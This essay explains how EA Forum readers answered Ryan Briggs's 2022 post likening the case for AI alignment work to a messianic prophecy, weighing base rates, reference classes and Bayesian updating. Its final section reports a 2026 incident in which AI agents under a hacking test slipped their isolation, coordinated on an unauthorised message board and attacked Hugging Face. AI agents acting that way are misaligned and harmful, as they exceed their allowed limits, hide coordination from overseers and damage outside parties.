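# How readers of the Effective Altruism Forum answered Ryan Briggs's "The AI Messiah"

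## What Briggs argued and how he later restated it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members fund malaria nets and childhood vaccines and campaign for farm animals, and some work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This last group worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most mental tasks. "AI risk" here means the danger that such a system might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Alignment research is the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion site, where members publish essays and readers comment on them.

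In *The AI messiah*, a short essay he posted on the Forum on 5 May 2022, Ryan Briggs compared the case for alignment research to a religious prophecy. Briggs does not work on AI. The University of Guelph's page *Ryan Briggs* lists him as an associate professor of political science and development studies who researches the politics of reducing poverty, including where foreign aid projects are located within recipient countries. In *Making every dollar count*, a 2023 episode of the podcast In Pursuit of Development, he said that he regularly gave money for bed nets and vaccination incentives, and counted himself among the oldest people who would feel some affiliation with EA.

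### The argument

Briggs began by saying he would be direct and meant no disdain for religious people or people who worry about AI. He then told a parable in which a man walks up to you and announces that God is coming to earth. The man cannot give a date. It might be in a century or two, or later, but it might be in twenty years. If people have prepared by then, they will enjoy heaven on earth, and their descendants may settle the galaxy. Otherwise, they will all die or suffer something worse.

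According to Briggs, most arguments for large investments in alignment research have this same form. He left readers to work out the parallels. AGI takes the place of God, and nobody knows when it will arrive. The bad outcome is extinction or worse, and the good one is an age of plenty that could spread beyond Earth. Alignment research is the preparation, and because the date is uncertain, people ought to start now. Briggs admitted that the parable might sound glib, but he thought it captured the main claims and asked readers to tell him if he was wrong.

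Briggs then wrote that humanity has heard many claims of this form and that all of them so far have been wrong. He therefore put "very close to zero weight" on arguments of this kind. This is an example of the outside view, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims. A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, or events of a given kind have happened, in a set of past cases called the reference class. The inside view judges a claim by its own arguments and evidence, which for AI would include how the systems learn, how fast they are improving and whether anyone can control them. Briggs accepted that other people had inside-view reasons they found compelling, or preferred a different reference class, but said he was not going to argue about the content.

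In the post, Briggs named no failed prophecy and no particular argument for alignment spending, so a reader cannot count the cases or check how closely they match. Even if every past prophecy failed, the next could still come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from past results, gives the next claim a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. That is about 1 per cent after a hundred false prophecies and about 0.1 per cent after a thousand. But the formula treats all cases as alike, and the first thing readers disputed was whether AI belongs among them.

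Someone who cannot judge the technical arguments might instead defer to experts who are worried. Briggs said that surveys of experts or elites would not move him much if those people came from the community making the claim, or from communities close to it. He thought such evidence looked circular, and that people who had deferred to the equivalent authorities in the past would have been wrong.

A survey asking priests about the Second Coming, the return of Jesus that Christians expect, would be plainly circular. It would find many believers because people who reject the doctrine seldom become priests. A survey of alignment researchers is partly circular too, since worry about AI drew many of them to the work. The problem is less obvious for computer scientists who took up machine learning out of curiosity or for the salary. Briggs did not say whether such people belong to an "adjacent" community.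 If they do, he has ruled out nearly everyone who knows how the technology works; otherwise, their opinions still count as evidence.

Briggs ended the post by turning from AI to EA itself, which he thought had recreated a number of religious habits. Many members make a pledge and give away part of their income, as religious people tithe. Many keep special diets. They travel to large gatherings to discuss the community's ethical concerns, and meet in small groups to discuss key texts written by a recognisable elite. He suggested that it may therefore not be very surprising that some of them want to prepare for a messiah, since religious communities fairly often come up with such ideas.

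This last passage is separate from the base-rate argument. In it, Briggs suggested why people in EA might find the AI story attractive, and his explanation could be correct even if the story were true. He was describing people like himself. He wrote "us" throughout the passage, and he later told In Pursuit of Development that he had been a vegetarian for ten years and was giving a growing share of his income to charity.

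### What he said he was trying to do

The Forum lists 44 comments under the post, and moderators deleted one sub-thread. The remaining comments are mostly civil, and one commenter upvoted a reply by Briggs because he had written "I appreciate the pushback."

In his replies, Briggs repeatedly played down what he was asking readers to conclude. When a commenter, Jackson, asked which past claims he had in mind, he described claims that a god-like creature may arrive soon and bring heaven on earth for those who do the right things first, and ruin otherwise. This is what "messianic claim" means in the discussion. He added that he was not trying to dissuade anyone from believing that AGI might be a large risk to humanity. He wanted to show how messianic that claim was because he found this interesting and thought that people who care about AGI might benefit from knowing how they sound to some outsiders.

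He told another commenter, Richard, much the same thing. He called the likeness interesting "sociologically", but also said it was remarkable to believe that this time the god-like figure really would appear. He called religions "kind of amazing" and did not mean the comparison between EA and religion as a criticism. He wrote that few other human institutions have reproduced themselves and shaped behaviour in fairly consistent ways over thousands of years, and he thought EA could learn from religions.

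These modest aims are in tension with "very close to zero weight", though they don't strictly contradict it. A person can describe a resemblance and also state a belief, but in the post Briggs's belief depends on the resemblance. He puts the AI argument in a reference class because of its form, and he gives it almost no weight because that class has a terrible record. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has a reason to doubt the case for alignment spending, whatever Briggs intended.

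*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by another Forum writer, argues that EA should rank climate change above AI alignment. It holds that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel Christian ones, that the Christian ones are untrustworthy, and that climate change has no such parallel. It grants that AI is a risk and that alignment may still be a priority. Briggs never proposed a ranking of causes, but his premises point toward a similar conclusion, and readers who took his post as an argument against AI work were not misreading it.

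The argument's strength depends on what Briggs meant by "weight". He may have meant that no argument of this form could persuade him. If so, it is hard to see what the inside view could contribute, since he would encounter even the best evidence about AI as part of an argument he had already discounted. Or he may have meant that such claims start with a very low probability, which evidence could raise.

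Invented figures show how far evidence can still raise the probability under the second reading. Suppose a hundred earlier claims have failed, so Laplace's rule gives this one a chance of 1 in 102, or odds of 1 to 101. Someone then finds evidence fifty times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by fifty, giving 50 to 101, or a probability of about one in three. A poor record means more evidence is needed, but someone who has not yet looked at the evidence cannot decide whether the claim is true from the record alone.

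Briggs's replies fit this second reading better. He told Jackson that his comparison felt like "the natural opening position" for thinking about AGI, and that it was "totally okay" for people with inside-view evidence to keep believing the claim. A person can be argued out of an opening position. If the post had said so, it would have drawn less criticism, but it would also have been much milder.

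### The question about Abrahamic cultures

One commenter who challenged Briggs had returned to the post because it had never made sense to them, though it evidently had to many others. They had first attributed the difference to tribal feeling for or against longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They now suggested that readers might instead have different expectations about how appealing religion is and how readily an idea maps onto Christianity.

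The commenter asked whether Briggs had close friends who grew up in non-Abrahamic cultures. To the commenter, much of the post seemed to assume that something like religion, or even one specific form of it, is nearly universal among humans. This felt alien to them, even though their upbringing had not been particularly atheist by Chinese standards and their mother had converted to Christianity.

Briggs replied that he had such friends now but not when he was young, and that he was "pretty steeped in Abrahamic cultural influences". He did not accept that the post presumed anything about universal religious experience. He has a point, since nothing in the post requires every culture to have a messiah. But the commenter's objection has some basis, because the post speaks of what "humanity" has seen and what "religious communities" tend to produce without distinguishing traditions that expect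 a saviour from those that do not.

He then said that he would now write the piece a little differently and try harder to separate two ideas. The first was that messianic claims about AI are very likely wrong, and he was "as convinced as ever" of this. The second was that many people who talk about AI come from cultures that are Abrahamic or strongly influenced by Abrahamic thinking, and they may use the story they already know to express their hopes and fears about the technology. So he remained very sceptical of the specific claims, but did not think that anyone should "jump from that to complacency around AI."

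Briggs presented this as a clarification, but he took back a fair amount of his original argument. In the original post, he treated the messianic form of arguments for alignment spending as a reason to doubt them. In the later version, that form may mainly reflect the speaker's background, and an engineer who borrows the language of prophecy may still be frightened of something real. The failures of past prophets are then a good reason to distrust the borrowed language, with its god-like being and its choice between heaven and ruin, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the technology is dangerous. A reader could agree with the whole later comment and still want to spend heavily on alignment, which would be strange for someone persuaded by the original post.

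The cultural explanation is only a guess, and Briggs worded it as one. One could test it by checking whether people from other traditions who worry about AI describe the danger in the same terms. The commenter's puzzlement is slight evidence, from one person, that the parallel does not seem natural to everyone.

Briggs also left it unclear which claims count as messianic. The definition he gave Jackson has two parts, paradise for the prepared and destruction for the unprepared, but many warnings about AI contain only the second. Someone who says that AGI might kill everyone, and promises nothing if it does not, falls outside that definition. Briggs never said whether he would be "very skeptical" of that person too, which is probably the question that matters most to people deciding what to fund.

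Briggs does not appear to have written another essay about AI. His later Forum post, *the capability approach*, is about how to measure human welfare. In the April 2023 podcast he said that most of EA's money and people go to global health and development, and that talk of an AI utopia or dystopia "gets overplayed because it's so interesting and fun to talk about". He also said he did not regard work on AI as fringe or useless. He was complaining about how much attention AI receives, which is compatible with either version of his argument.

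On the Forum, where he posts as ryancbriggs, he has argued that organisations serving the whole movement should not favour particular causes, including AI, and said that he had been "upset with 80k" (the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours). More recently, he has discussed whether foreign aid damages the governments that receive it. He warns that theory in this field is weak and that researchers have often expected aid to do harm when it apparently did none. The 2022 post reflects a similar distrust of plausible stories, though he does not make the connection himself.

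## Which past predictions the AI argument should be compared with

Jackson, the commenter who asked Briggs which past claims he had in mind, agreed that prophecies of a supernatural apocalypse have a bad track record. But Jackson thought that a class of only such prophecies leaves out "pretty technically-grounded concerns about AI". A wider class, of warnings about huge changes that sounded unbelievable at the time, includes some important warnings that came true, and Jackson described three.

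In the first, it is 1942 and a physicist tells you that atomic weapons are coming, perhaps in ten years or perhaps in a hundred, and that humanity might go extinct if it does not prepare. In the second, it is January 2020. A doctor does not know whether a new disease kills 0.1 per cent of patients or 10 per cent, but warns that it could spread worldwide and kill millions unless the authorities lock down a whole province today. In the third, it is 1519 and you rule the Aztec empire. A scout reports that white-skinned people have landed from giant boats, and a few priests wonder whether the god Quetzalcoatl has returned. You dismiss this as crazy because the same priests have told you for years that the sun might not come up tomorrow. Soon the invaders fight their way to your capital and destroy your civilisation.

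The Aztec example is the most direct answer to Briggs, because the ruler reasons much as Briggs recommends. The priests had a terrible record and the ruler was right to distrust their theology, but the scout had seen real ships. People can describe a real danger in religious terms, and when they do, their past mistakes about religion are poor evidence about whether the danger exists. Many historians doubt that the Aztecs took the Spanish for gods, but Jackson's argument does not depend on that.

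Jackson went further and suggested that sudden European invasions might outnumber religious prophecies of the end of the world, in which case the base rate would favour transformational change "decisively". But this compares a count of events with a count of claims. Briggs was asking how often people who warn of disaster are right. A long list of invasions shows that such disasters happen, but answering his question would also require counting the warnings that came to nothing, and most of those are forgotten.

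What counts as a correct prediction is also less clear than it looks. Atomic weapons arrived three years after Jackson's imagined conversation, but the extinction has not followed. Covid killed millions, yet people still disagree about whether the alarm was justified. Michael Lind's essay against rushed AI regulation, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), uses the pandemic in its headline as an example of overreaction.

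### Briggs's definition and the case of foreign conquest

Briggs answered by defining a messianic claim as one that people who prepare for a god-like being will enter paradise and people who do not will face ruin. He called this class of claims narrower than "all transformative change" but broader than one tied to a single kind of technology. He thought he and Jackson probably agreed that such claims are rarely correct.

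The definition excludes two of Jackson's three examples, since neither a bomb nor a virus is a god-like creature and nobody promised paradise to those who prepared for them. Another commenter thought the third, the arrival of conquerors with overwhelming force, fitted surprisingly well, because to a society with weaker weapons it might feel a lot like what Briggs had described. But this commenter could think of far more cases in which something terrible happened than cases in which preparation brought anything like heaven. The closest to a heavenly outcome was perhaps the Perry Expedition, the American naval mission that pressed Japan to open its ports in 1853 and 1854, after which Japan rapidly industrialised. Still, the commenter did not think it had been wrong to believe beforehand that foreign technology could do a lot of good, or that the foreigners could in theory be negotiated with.

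Jackson replied that the examples were meant to show that AI resembles new technologies, plagues or foreign invasions at least as much as it resembles Christian prophecy, not that stories about arriving gods come true. In Jackson's view, European conquest was an especially apt comparison because tiny groups had overwhelmed large societies through better technology and knowledge. An advanced AI would also start out heavily outnumbered, but might have a huge advantage in intelligence.

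Jackson then offered the Musket Wars in response to a request for cases in which knowing about the Europeans had helped anyone. Between 1807 and 1837, the Māori of New Zealand fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids among themselves after acquiring European muskets. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika used his guns to raid peoples who still fought with wooden and stone weapons. He made captives prepare flax, which he traded for more muskets, and other tribes armed themselves in response. By 1833 the fighting had reached almost the whole country. Tribes that armed early could take territory from their enemies, but the Māori as a whole lost badly. Jackson admitted that this was "not a very inspiring story" for anyone thinking about an arms race in AI.

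The Māori case also differs from Briggs's parable in the effect of preparation, though nobody in the thread remarked on this. Preparation is good for everyone in the parable, but when each Māori tribe sensibly prepared for itself, the preparation caused much of the killing. If AI is more like muskets than like a returning god, "we need to be ready" is incomplete advice without saying who "we" are.

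### Whether the two stories have the same form

Several readers thought Briggs was wrong to see the AI argument as having the form of a messiah story. Jackson wrote that believers in the classic messiah story know what the god intends and values, while people who worry about AI fear that its values will be unknown or incomprehensible. The messiah also already exists and arrives from elsewhere, whereas people would build the AI themselves. Jackson thought this made the AI story more like one about sorcerers who summon demons.

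Another commenter said that preparing for a messiah by acting morally seemed vague and unchanging, while work on AI safety keeps changing as researchers learn. The commenter still found the resemblance between the two expectations interesting.

Another reader cited Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, which, the reader said, separates religious apocalypse, in which God is in control, from the secular idea of a risk that would destroy everything of value and that only humanity can stop. The reader was unsure how far people keep to this distinction in practice. Moynihan, a writer and visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, returned to the subject in his 2024 essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. In a passage that the blog post *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024) quotes, he grants that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear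 it both expect a threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may dissolve. But those who fear it "emphatically want to avert any such fate", whereas Christians who expect the Second Coming generally look forward to it.

However, prophecies also include calls to act, as the AI argument does. An outline of apocalyptic stories from the US Social Science Research Council begins with a prophecy that is also a moral call to prepare. In the religious versions, a divine figure often steps in later to save or judge humanity. The AI argument therefore differs from these stories in who decides the outcome.

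Some of these differences damage Briggs's argument more than others. A difference matters to a base rate if it helps explain why the earlier claims failed. Whether people know the values of the AI or messiah has little to do with whether it will come. Who is in control matters more to what people should do about the danger than to whether the danger is real. The fact that people are building AI is much more important, because the prophets never had a construction project to point to.

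### How many prophecies there have been

Jackson also asked how many independent messianic claims there are. Jackson named Christianity and Judaism, was unsure about Islam, and thought most religions have heroes but no hidden god who is about to return and transform the world. This undercounts somewhat, since many Muslims await a deliverer called the Mahdi and many Buddhists a future Buddha called Maitreya. Even so, Jackson was right that many prophecies can come from a few sources. Samuel Rubinstein, writing for UnHerd (2026), mentions Christ's apostles, the Fifth Monarchists of seventeenth-century England and the followers of William Miller, who expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. Miller thought he had found the date in the Book of Daniel, and the Fifth Monarchists took their name from the same book. The failure of many readings of Daniel mainly shows that Daniel is no guide to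 the date of the apocalypse.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next prediction will come true as (hits + 1)/(cases + 2), which is about 1 per cent after a hundred failures. The estimate depends heavily on how past predictions are counted. All the counts in this table are invented.

| How someone might count | Hits and cases | Chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred messianic claims, all false | 0 of 100 | 1/102, about 1% |
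| Six warnings of huge change, half of them true | 3 of 6 | 4/8, or 50% |
| The hundred messianic claims, treated as two traditions | 0 of 2 | 1/4, or 25% |

The 25 per cent is not a real estimate, because the rule starts at 50 per cent before any cases are counted and two failures cannot move it very far. It does show that two independent cases are too few to justify a number close to zero. But two is probably too low a count. Miller's failure in 1844 was partly a fresh disappointment and partly an old mistake repeated, so the hundred claims should count as somewhere between two and a hundred independent cases, and nobody in the thread had a way to work out how many.

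If Christianity is the source of so many messianic stories, Jackson argued, it may also have shaped how people talk about AI. Jackson saw its influence in novels such as *Dune* and in the habit of treating politicians as saviours. AI might or might not be a real worry, but Jackson found it suspicious that people are "ramming it into" the format of a messianic prophecy, and thought they may be misunderstanding a real risk to make it fit. Jackson mentioned a less familiar version of the danger, discussed by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which many systems gradually transform the economy and no single machine turns on its makers. People may underrate that version because it is complicated and makes a worse story. Briggs later restated his own view in a way that came close to Jackson's.

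### Failed warnings without any gods

The wider class has its own problem, because it must also include secular warnings that failed. The best known came from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) sold 3 million copies, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026). Ehrlich wrote that the world would suffer "vast famines" sometime between 1970 and 1985, in a passage that the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* quotes, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve, which did not happen. Large famines, meaning those that killed more than 100,000 people each, killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the world's population was more than twice as large, according to figures that an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) credits to Our World in Data.

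Critics of AI warnings used this record in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared Coxon's words with Ehrlich's famine forecast and President Carter's 1977 warning about oil. A week later, the political scientist John Mueller listed failed predictions of world war and nuclear war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). In November, Ben Recht compared AI forecasts with Ehrlich's and with the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), and argued that charts and simulations give old fears an illusion of objectivity.

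To continue the invented example, suppose someone adds 24 failed secular forecasts to the class with three hits in six. The class now has three hits in thirty, and Laplace's rule gives 4/32, or 12.5 per cent, which is far below 50 per cent and far above 1 per cent. Someone who remembered more failures could push the estimate lower.

Some failures are hard to score, though. Jackson counts atomic weapons as a hit while Mueller counts the expected nuclear war as a miss, and both are right, because the weapons were built but the war didn't happen. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Ehrlich argued that he had meant his warnings to do that, and Population Connection, an American group concerned with population growth, adds that he blamed his mistakes about farming on the unforeseeable rise in crop yields known as the Green Revolution. Prevention is a weak excuse for Ehrlich, whose main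 remedy was fewer births, but a better one for people who warned of nuclear war and campaigned for arms control. Mueller also complained that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent can declare themselves 90 per cent right if nothing happens. But an estimate that low also means that a single quiet decade could not refute them.

Predictions of extinction also differ from other predictions because nobody would survive to record a true one. Anyone looking back will therefore find that they have all failed, whether extinction is very unlikely or humanity has just been lucky. This weakens only the "we will perish" half of Briggs's record as evidence. If a god had arrived and brought heaven on earth, many people would have witnessed it, and there are no such witnesses. People also survive smaller catastrophes, so historians can still use those to learn how often people foresee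 disaster.

### Base-rate tennis

Jackson eventually doubted that this debate was getting very far, and called it "base-rate tennis". One side proposes a class of past predictions in which the AI claim looks absurd, the other proposes one in which it looks plausible, and neither has a rule for deciding which class is better. Jackson thought the exercise might make someone a little more sceptical, but would change their view far less than learning the details of each problem and forming an inside view.

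Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, had complained about "reference class tennis" in a similar argument on the discussion site LessWrong (*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, 2010). He was answering a user called taw, who had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world and said such beliefs had a success rate of 0 per cent. Hanson had chosen a different class, the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. From these he projected that a future economy might double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled the class they chose.

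Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for homework. If a student planned to finish three assignments about ten days early but finished each a day or two before the deadline, the fourth will probably be finished a day or two before the deadline too, whatever the student says. But he required that the past cases differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. Neither side's comparisons in the Forum discussion meet this condition well. The prophecies Briggs cites resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a computer program. Jackson's examples of a bomb, a virus and an invasion differ so much from each other that AI hardly stands out among them, but that variety also makes them a poor guide to AI.

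Hanson objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He said that he had engaged with the arguments about AI at length, and that pointing out that a kind of argument tends to be weak is not the same as trying to end a conversation. He had also answered an earlier version of the complaint in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a mailing-list exchange. Yudkowsky told him there that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view, and Hanson suggested looking at the times when someone had predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. This good reply would help Briggs, since prophets also say that this time is different, but it doesn't settle the question, because some things really are new.

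### Working on AI risk anyway

One commenter thought people could avoid much of this dispute. A person could think Briggs's view had a significant chance of being right and still think that working on AI risk was very good in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each was. The commenter argued that an AI takeover would be extremely bad and that the problem was exceptionally neglected, so extra work might make an unusually large difference.

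The arithmetic works for someone who is only partly convinced by Briggs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person is 80 per cent sure he is right and the risk is practically zero, but would otherwise put it at 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is then about 2 per cent, which most people would think worth some effort to reduce if everyone might die. For a reader as sure as Briggs, the risk could be thousands of times smaller. The case for acting would then rest only on the size of the disaster, and the man in the parable could make the same case for preparing for God.

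The commenter felt there was "something sleazy and motivated" about the defence but found it hard to see where it went wrong. One possible fault is that it assumes a false alarm does no harm beyond the wasted effort. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says that the work of Ehrlich and his wife Anne on population encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. It also credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception more available. A proper calculation would have to include both the harms and the benefits that a failed warning can have.

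In a reply, one commenter raised a more practical doubt. They found it hard to imagine anyone doing really good "mission-critical" research while thinking that AI risk was probably not an issue, but that smart people disagreed and the expected value was high. They allowed that others in EA might be better suited to "grim determination", and thought it much more reasonable to donate or do engineering work on those terms. Unlike a donor, who has to be persuaded only once, a researcher has to keep deciding which parts of the problem are real.

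## Whether resemblance to religion matters once the evidence can be examined

Several readers objected to Briggs's argument because a claim can sound exactly like a prophecy and still be true. They argued that anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should look at AI rather than at whether the warnings resemble religion.

Richard argued that the claim about AI may be right even if many claims of a similar form are wrong. Richard thought there was a lot of reason to believe that AGI would be dangerous and that people were not ready for it, and said that Briggs would have to address that reasoning to be convincing. Richard did not give the reasons, so the comment shows only that AI could be an exception, which Briggs had not denied.

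Briggs agreed that people had inside-view reasons for their worry, but replied that it was still "quite remarkable" to accept that the god-like figure had failed to appear every other time and yet believe that "this time we're right". He expected many people to find this answer unsatisfactory, and with some reason. A remarkable belief needs a lot of evidence, but calling it remarkable doesn't show how much evidence there is.

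The two positions are compatible under Bayes' rule, since a low base rate sets only the starting probability, which evidence can raise. The final probability depends on the one a person starts with, as these invented figures show.

| Starting probability | After evidence 20 times likelier if the claim is true | After evidence 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
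| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

"Very close to zero" probably belongs in one of the lower rows. A person who starts at 0.01 per cent and gives the evidence the same weight ends up at 0.2 per cent, about one-eightieth of the final estimate of someone who starts at 1 per cent. So the choice of reference class still matters after people have examined the evidence, unless that evidence is overwhelming.

Three other commenters made versions of Richard's objection, and Briggs answered none of them.

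### Climate warnings in the same form

One of the three rewrote the parable as a speech by an environmentalist, who warns that a terrible disaster is coming because of human greed and mistakes, maybe in 100 or 200 years, but maybe in 20. The environmentalist says that people could all die if they carry on as they are, but that if they change their ways they will avert the disaster, solve many of their other problems and live in harmony. The commenter granted that some environmentalists seem very ideological, such as those who oppose nuclear and hydroelectric power or claim the world will end in 12 years, but did not think this was a strong reason to doubt climate change.

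The rewriting works because almost any serious warning can sound like a prophecy: something terrible is coming, nobody knows quite when, and people should act now. If true warnings have this form as often as false ones, the form doesn't help us tell them apart. But the comparison doesn't show that the AI warning is true. People have reason to believe climate scientists because of measurements and tested models, and someone worried about AI would need evidence of their own.

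*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, written by an undergraduate studying philosophy and religious studies, appeared on the Forum in August 2022 and ranks climate change above AI alignment. It argues that anyone who predicts the end of the world must distinguish the prediction clearly from all the failed ones and explain why the difference makes it credible. It holds that climate scientists can do this. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and 10 gave a rate consistent with what later happened. The essay argues that AI researchers have no such evidence.

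AI research had a worse record. The essay cites James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI research in Britain, which found that most researchers were disappointed with the field's progress over the previous 25 years. It also cites Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government program that ran from 1981 to 1992, cost $850 million and achieved little. The author therefore objects to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is 10 per cent from AI and about 0.1 per cent from climate change.

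The essay uses the work of Robert Geraci, a religious-studies scholar, to explain the failed forecasts. Geraci argued that people who expect machines to bring a new world rely on evolution, instead of God, to guarantee it, and that they look forward to virtual bodies much as early Christians looked forward to glorified ones. Briggs was 95 per cent confident that the parallel was real and should count against the AI claims to some degree, but he was uncertain how much. That uncertainty is a serious gap, because if the parallel only lowered an estimate from 10 per cent to 9, it would not change anyone's priorities.

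The old failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Lighthill's researchers and the Japanese government expected useful machines too soon. Their mistake is a reason to distrust early dates for AGI, but it is little evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous if someone built it. By 2022 forecasters were often underestimating how fast AI would progress. One commenter listed AI achievements that had come sooner than expected, including the language model GPT-3 and the 2016 victory of Google's program over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and linked to a forecasting exercise in which AI had improved significantly faster than the forecasters predicted. Briggs had not known about these cases and said they made AI risk somewhat more credible.

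Another commenter, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, found it odd that the essay left out the "very strong apocalyptic tendencies" in climate circles. The commenter also thought the essay compared different things, since many intermediate predictions about warming and the speed of AI progress had come true, but the predicted apocalypse had not happened in either field. Briggs replied that the problem was the resemblance between AI stories and the religious stories of the same culture, not that AI stories were apocalyptic. Briggs said that AI stories had a virtual heaven and a single being that remakes the world, and that climate stories resembled religious ones much less.

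A third reader pointed out that most climate scientists do not predict human extinction, at least in their official work. The author was using "apocalyptic" for any global catastrophe, including a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of people. The comparison with Ord is therefore unfair, because his 0.1 per cent was an estimate for existential catastrophe, and he could still expect climate change to do enormous harm.

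One commenter asked whether the person who first proposed the greenhouse effect, in 1824 by the commenter's account and long before temperatures began to rise, was closer to a prophet than to a scientist. The commenter thought not, because a good theory can support a prediction before anyone observes the result, as when Einstein predicted gravitational waves a century before physicists detected them. The commenter believed that AI risk rested on theory and experiment in the same way. This answers the complaint that nobody has seen a dangerous AGI, but nobody can calculate what an AGI would do the way a physicist can calculate how much heat carbon dioxide traps.

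### The optimist and the weather

Another commenter under Briggs's post distinguished between trusting people who hold a belief and examining their reasons. If someone argues "People believe X, therefore X", it is fair to ask whether those people have bad reasons. A patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's word reasons this way, which makes sense because the doctor has evidence the patient lacks. So anyone who worries about AI only because other people in EA do should care about the track record of similar claims and of people who think in similar ways.

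But people can also look at the arguments and evidence for themselves. The commenter thought this was so much stronger than looking at anyone's final beliefs that those beliefs became basically irrelevant. Suppose you are outside on a clear, sunny day and the world's most optimistic man tells you that the weather is lovely. He would probably say so on a worse day too, so his opinion is weak evidence. You would still be wrong to doubt that the weather is nice, because you can see the sky.

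This is a good reply to the last part of Briggs's post, where he suggested that a community with religious habits might be drawn to the idea of a messiah. If he is right, people in EA would worry about AI whether or not it was dangerous. Their worry would then be weak evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. Under Bayes' rule, a statement that someone would make either way leaves the odds unchanged.

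The comparison is less helpful for judging the danger itself, because the optimist is describing today's weather and the AI claim is a forecast. A clear sky today does not rule out a storm next week, and predicting one requires a theory of how storms form. People who disagree about AI mostly accept the same facts about current systems but disagree about which theory is right. The judgement of an optimist or a pessimist affects which theories they find convincing, so it becomes relevant again.

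### If prayer worked

A fourth commenter extended Briggs's parable. In this version, the man shows that praying to the approaching god works, and that anyone who knows the rituals can get real benefits. People have already made billions of dollars from "industrialized prayer", and the prayers keep getting easier and more effective. The commenter wrote that you should take the god's approach very seriously if you have such proof and dismiss it if you don't, and that the difference is that "gods are imaginary, and AI is real."

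Of the versions Briggs left unanswered, this one does the most damage to his argument, because it rests on evidence that none of the failed prophets had. It also helps answer Jackson's question of why people in EA worry about AI rather than contact with an advanced alien civilisation or the discovery that we live in a simulation, when either would be as messianic as AGI. Jackson guessed that AI was more plausible, or that people could do more about it since they were designing it. Another difference is that people can already subscribe to an AI system and examine it, which they can't do with aliens.

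The evidence has grown since 2022. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public systems had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

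METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 27 hours or do everything a person can do in that time. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, so the time a person takes is closer to a new employee's than to that of someone who knows the project well. METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and most jobs are messy. Even so, AI systems have become far more capable than they were when the commenter wrote.

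But besides saying that a god exists, the man in the parable said that it would bring paradise or ruin, and working prayers do not show that. If anything, a god who reliably grants requests sounds friendly. Mueller mentions a warning that was based on real weapons but got the outcome wrong. After the First World War, in which armies had used chemical weapons extensively, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The next war was terrible, but armies almost never used chemical weapons in it.

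The 17 per cent in the table's top row falls to about 10 per cent if the claim is split in two. Suppose someone gives a 5 per cent chance that people will build AI far more capable than themselves, and a 20 per cent chance that such an AI, if built, will kill or permanently disempower them. Together these give the same 1 per cent as before. If the progress is 20 times more likely when such AI is coming than when it is not, the 5 per cent rises to 51 per cent. The 20 per cent stays where it was, because the progress is little evidence of what the AI would do. The overall risk is then about 10 per cent, and only evidence about danger could raise it above 20 per cent.

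### Evidence about danger

The clearest recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing these agents' hacking skills and was supposed to have isolated them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack lasted six days and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

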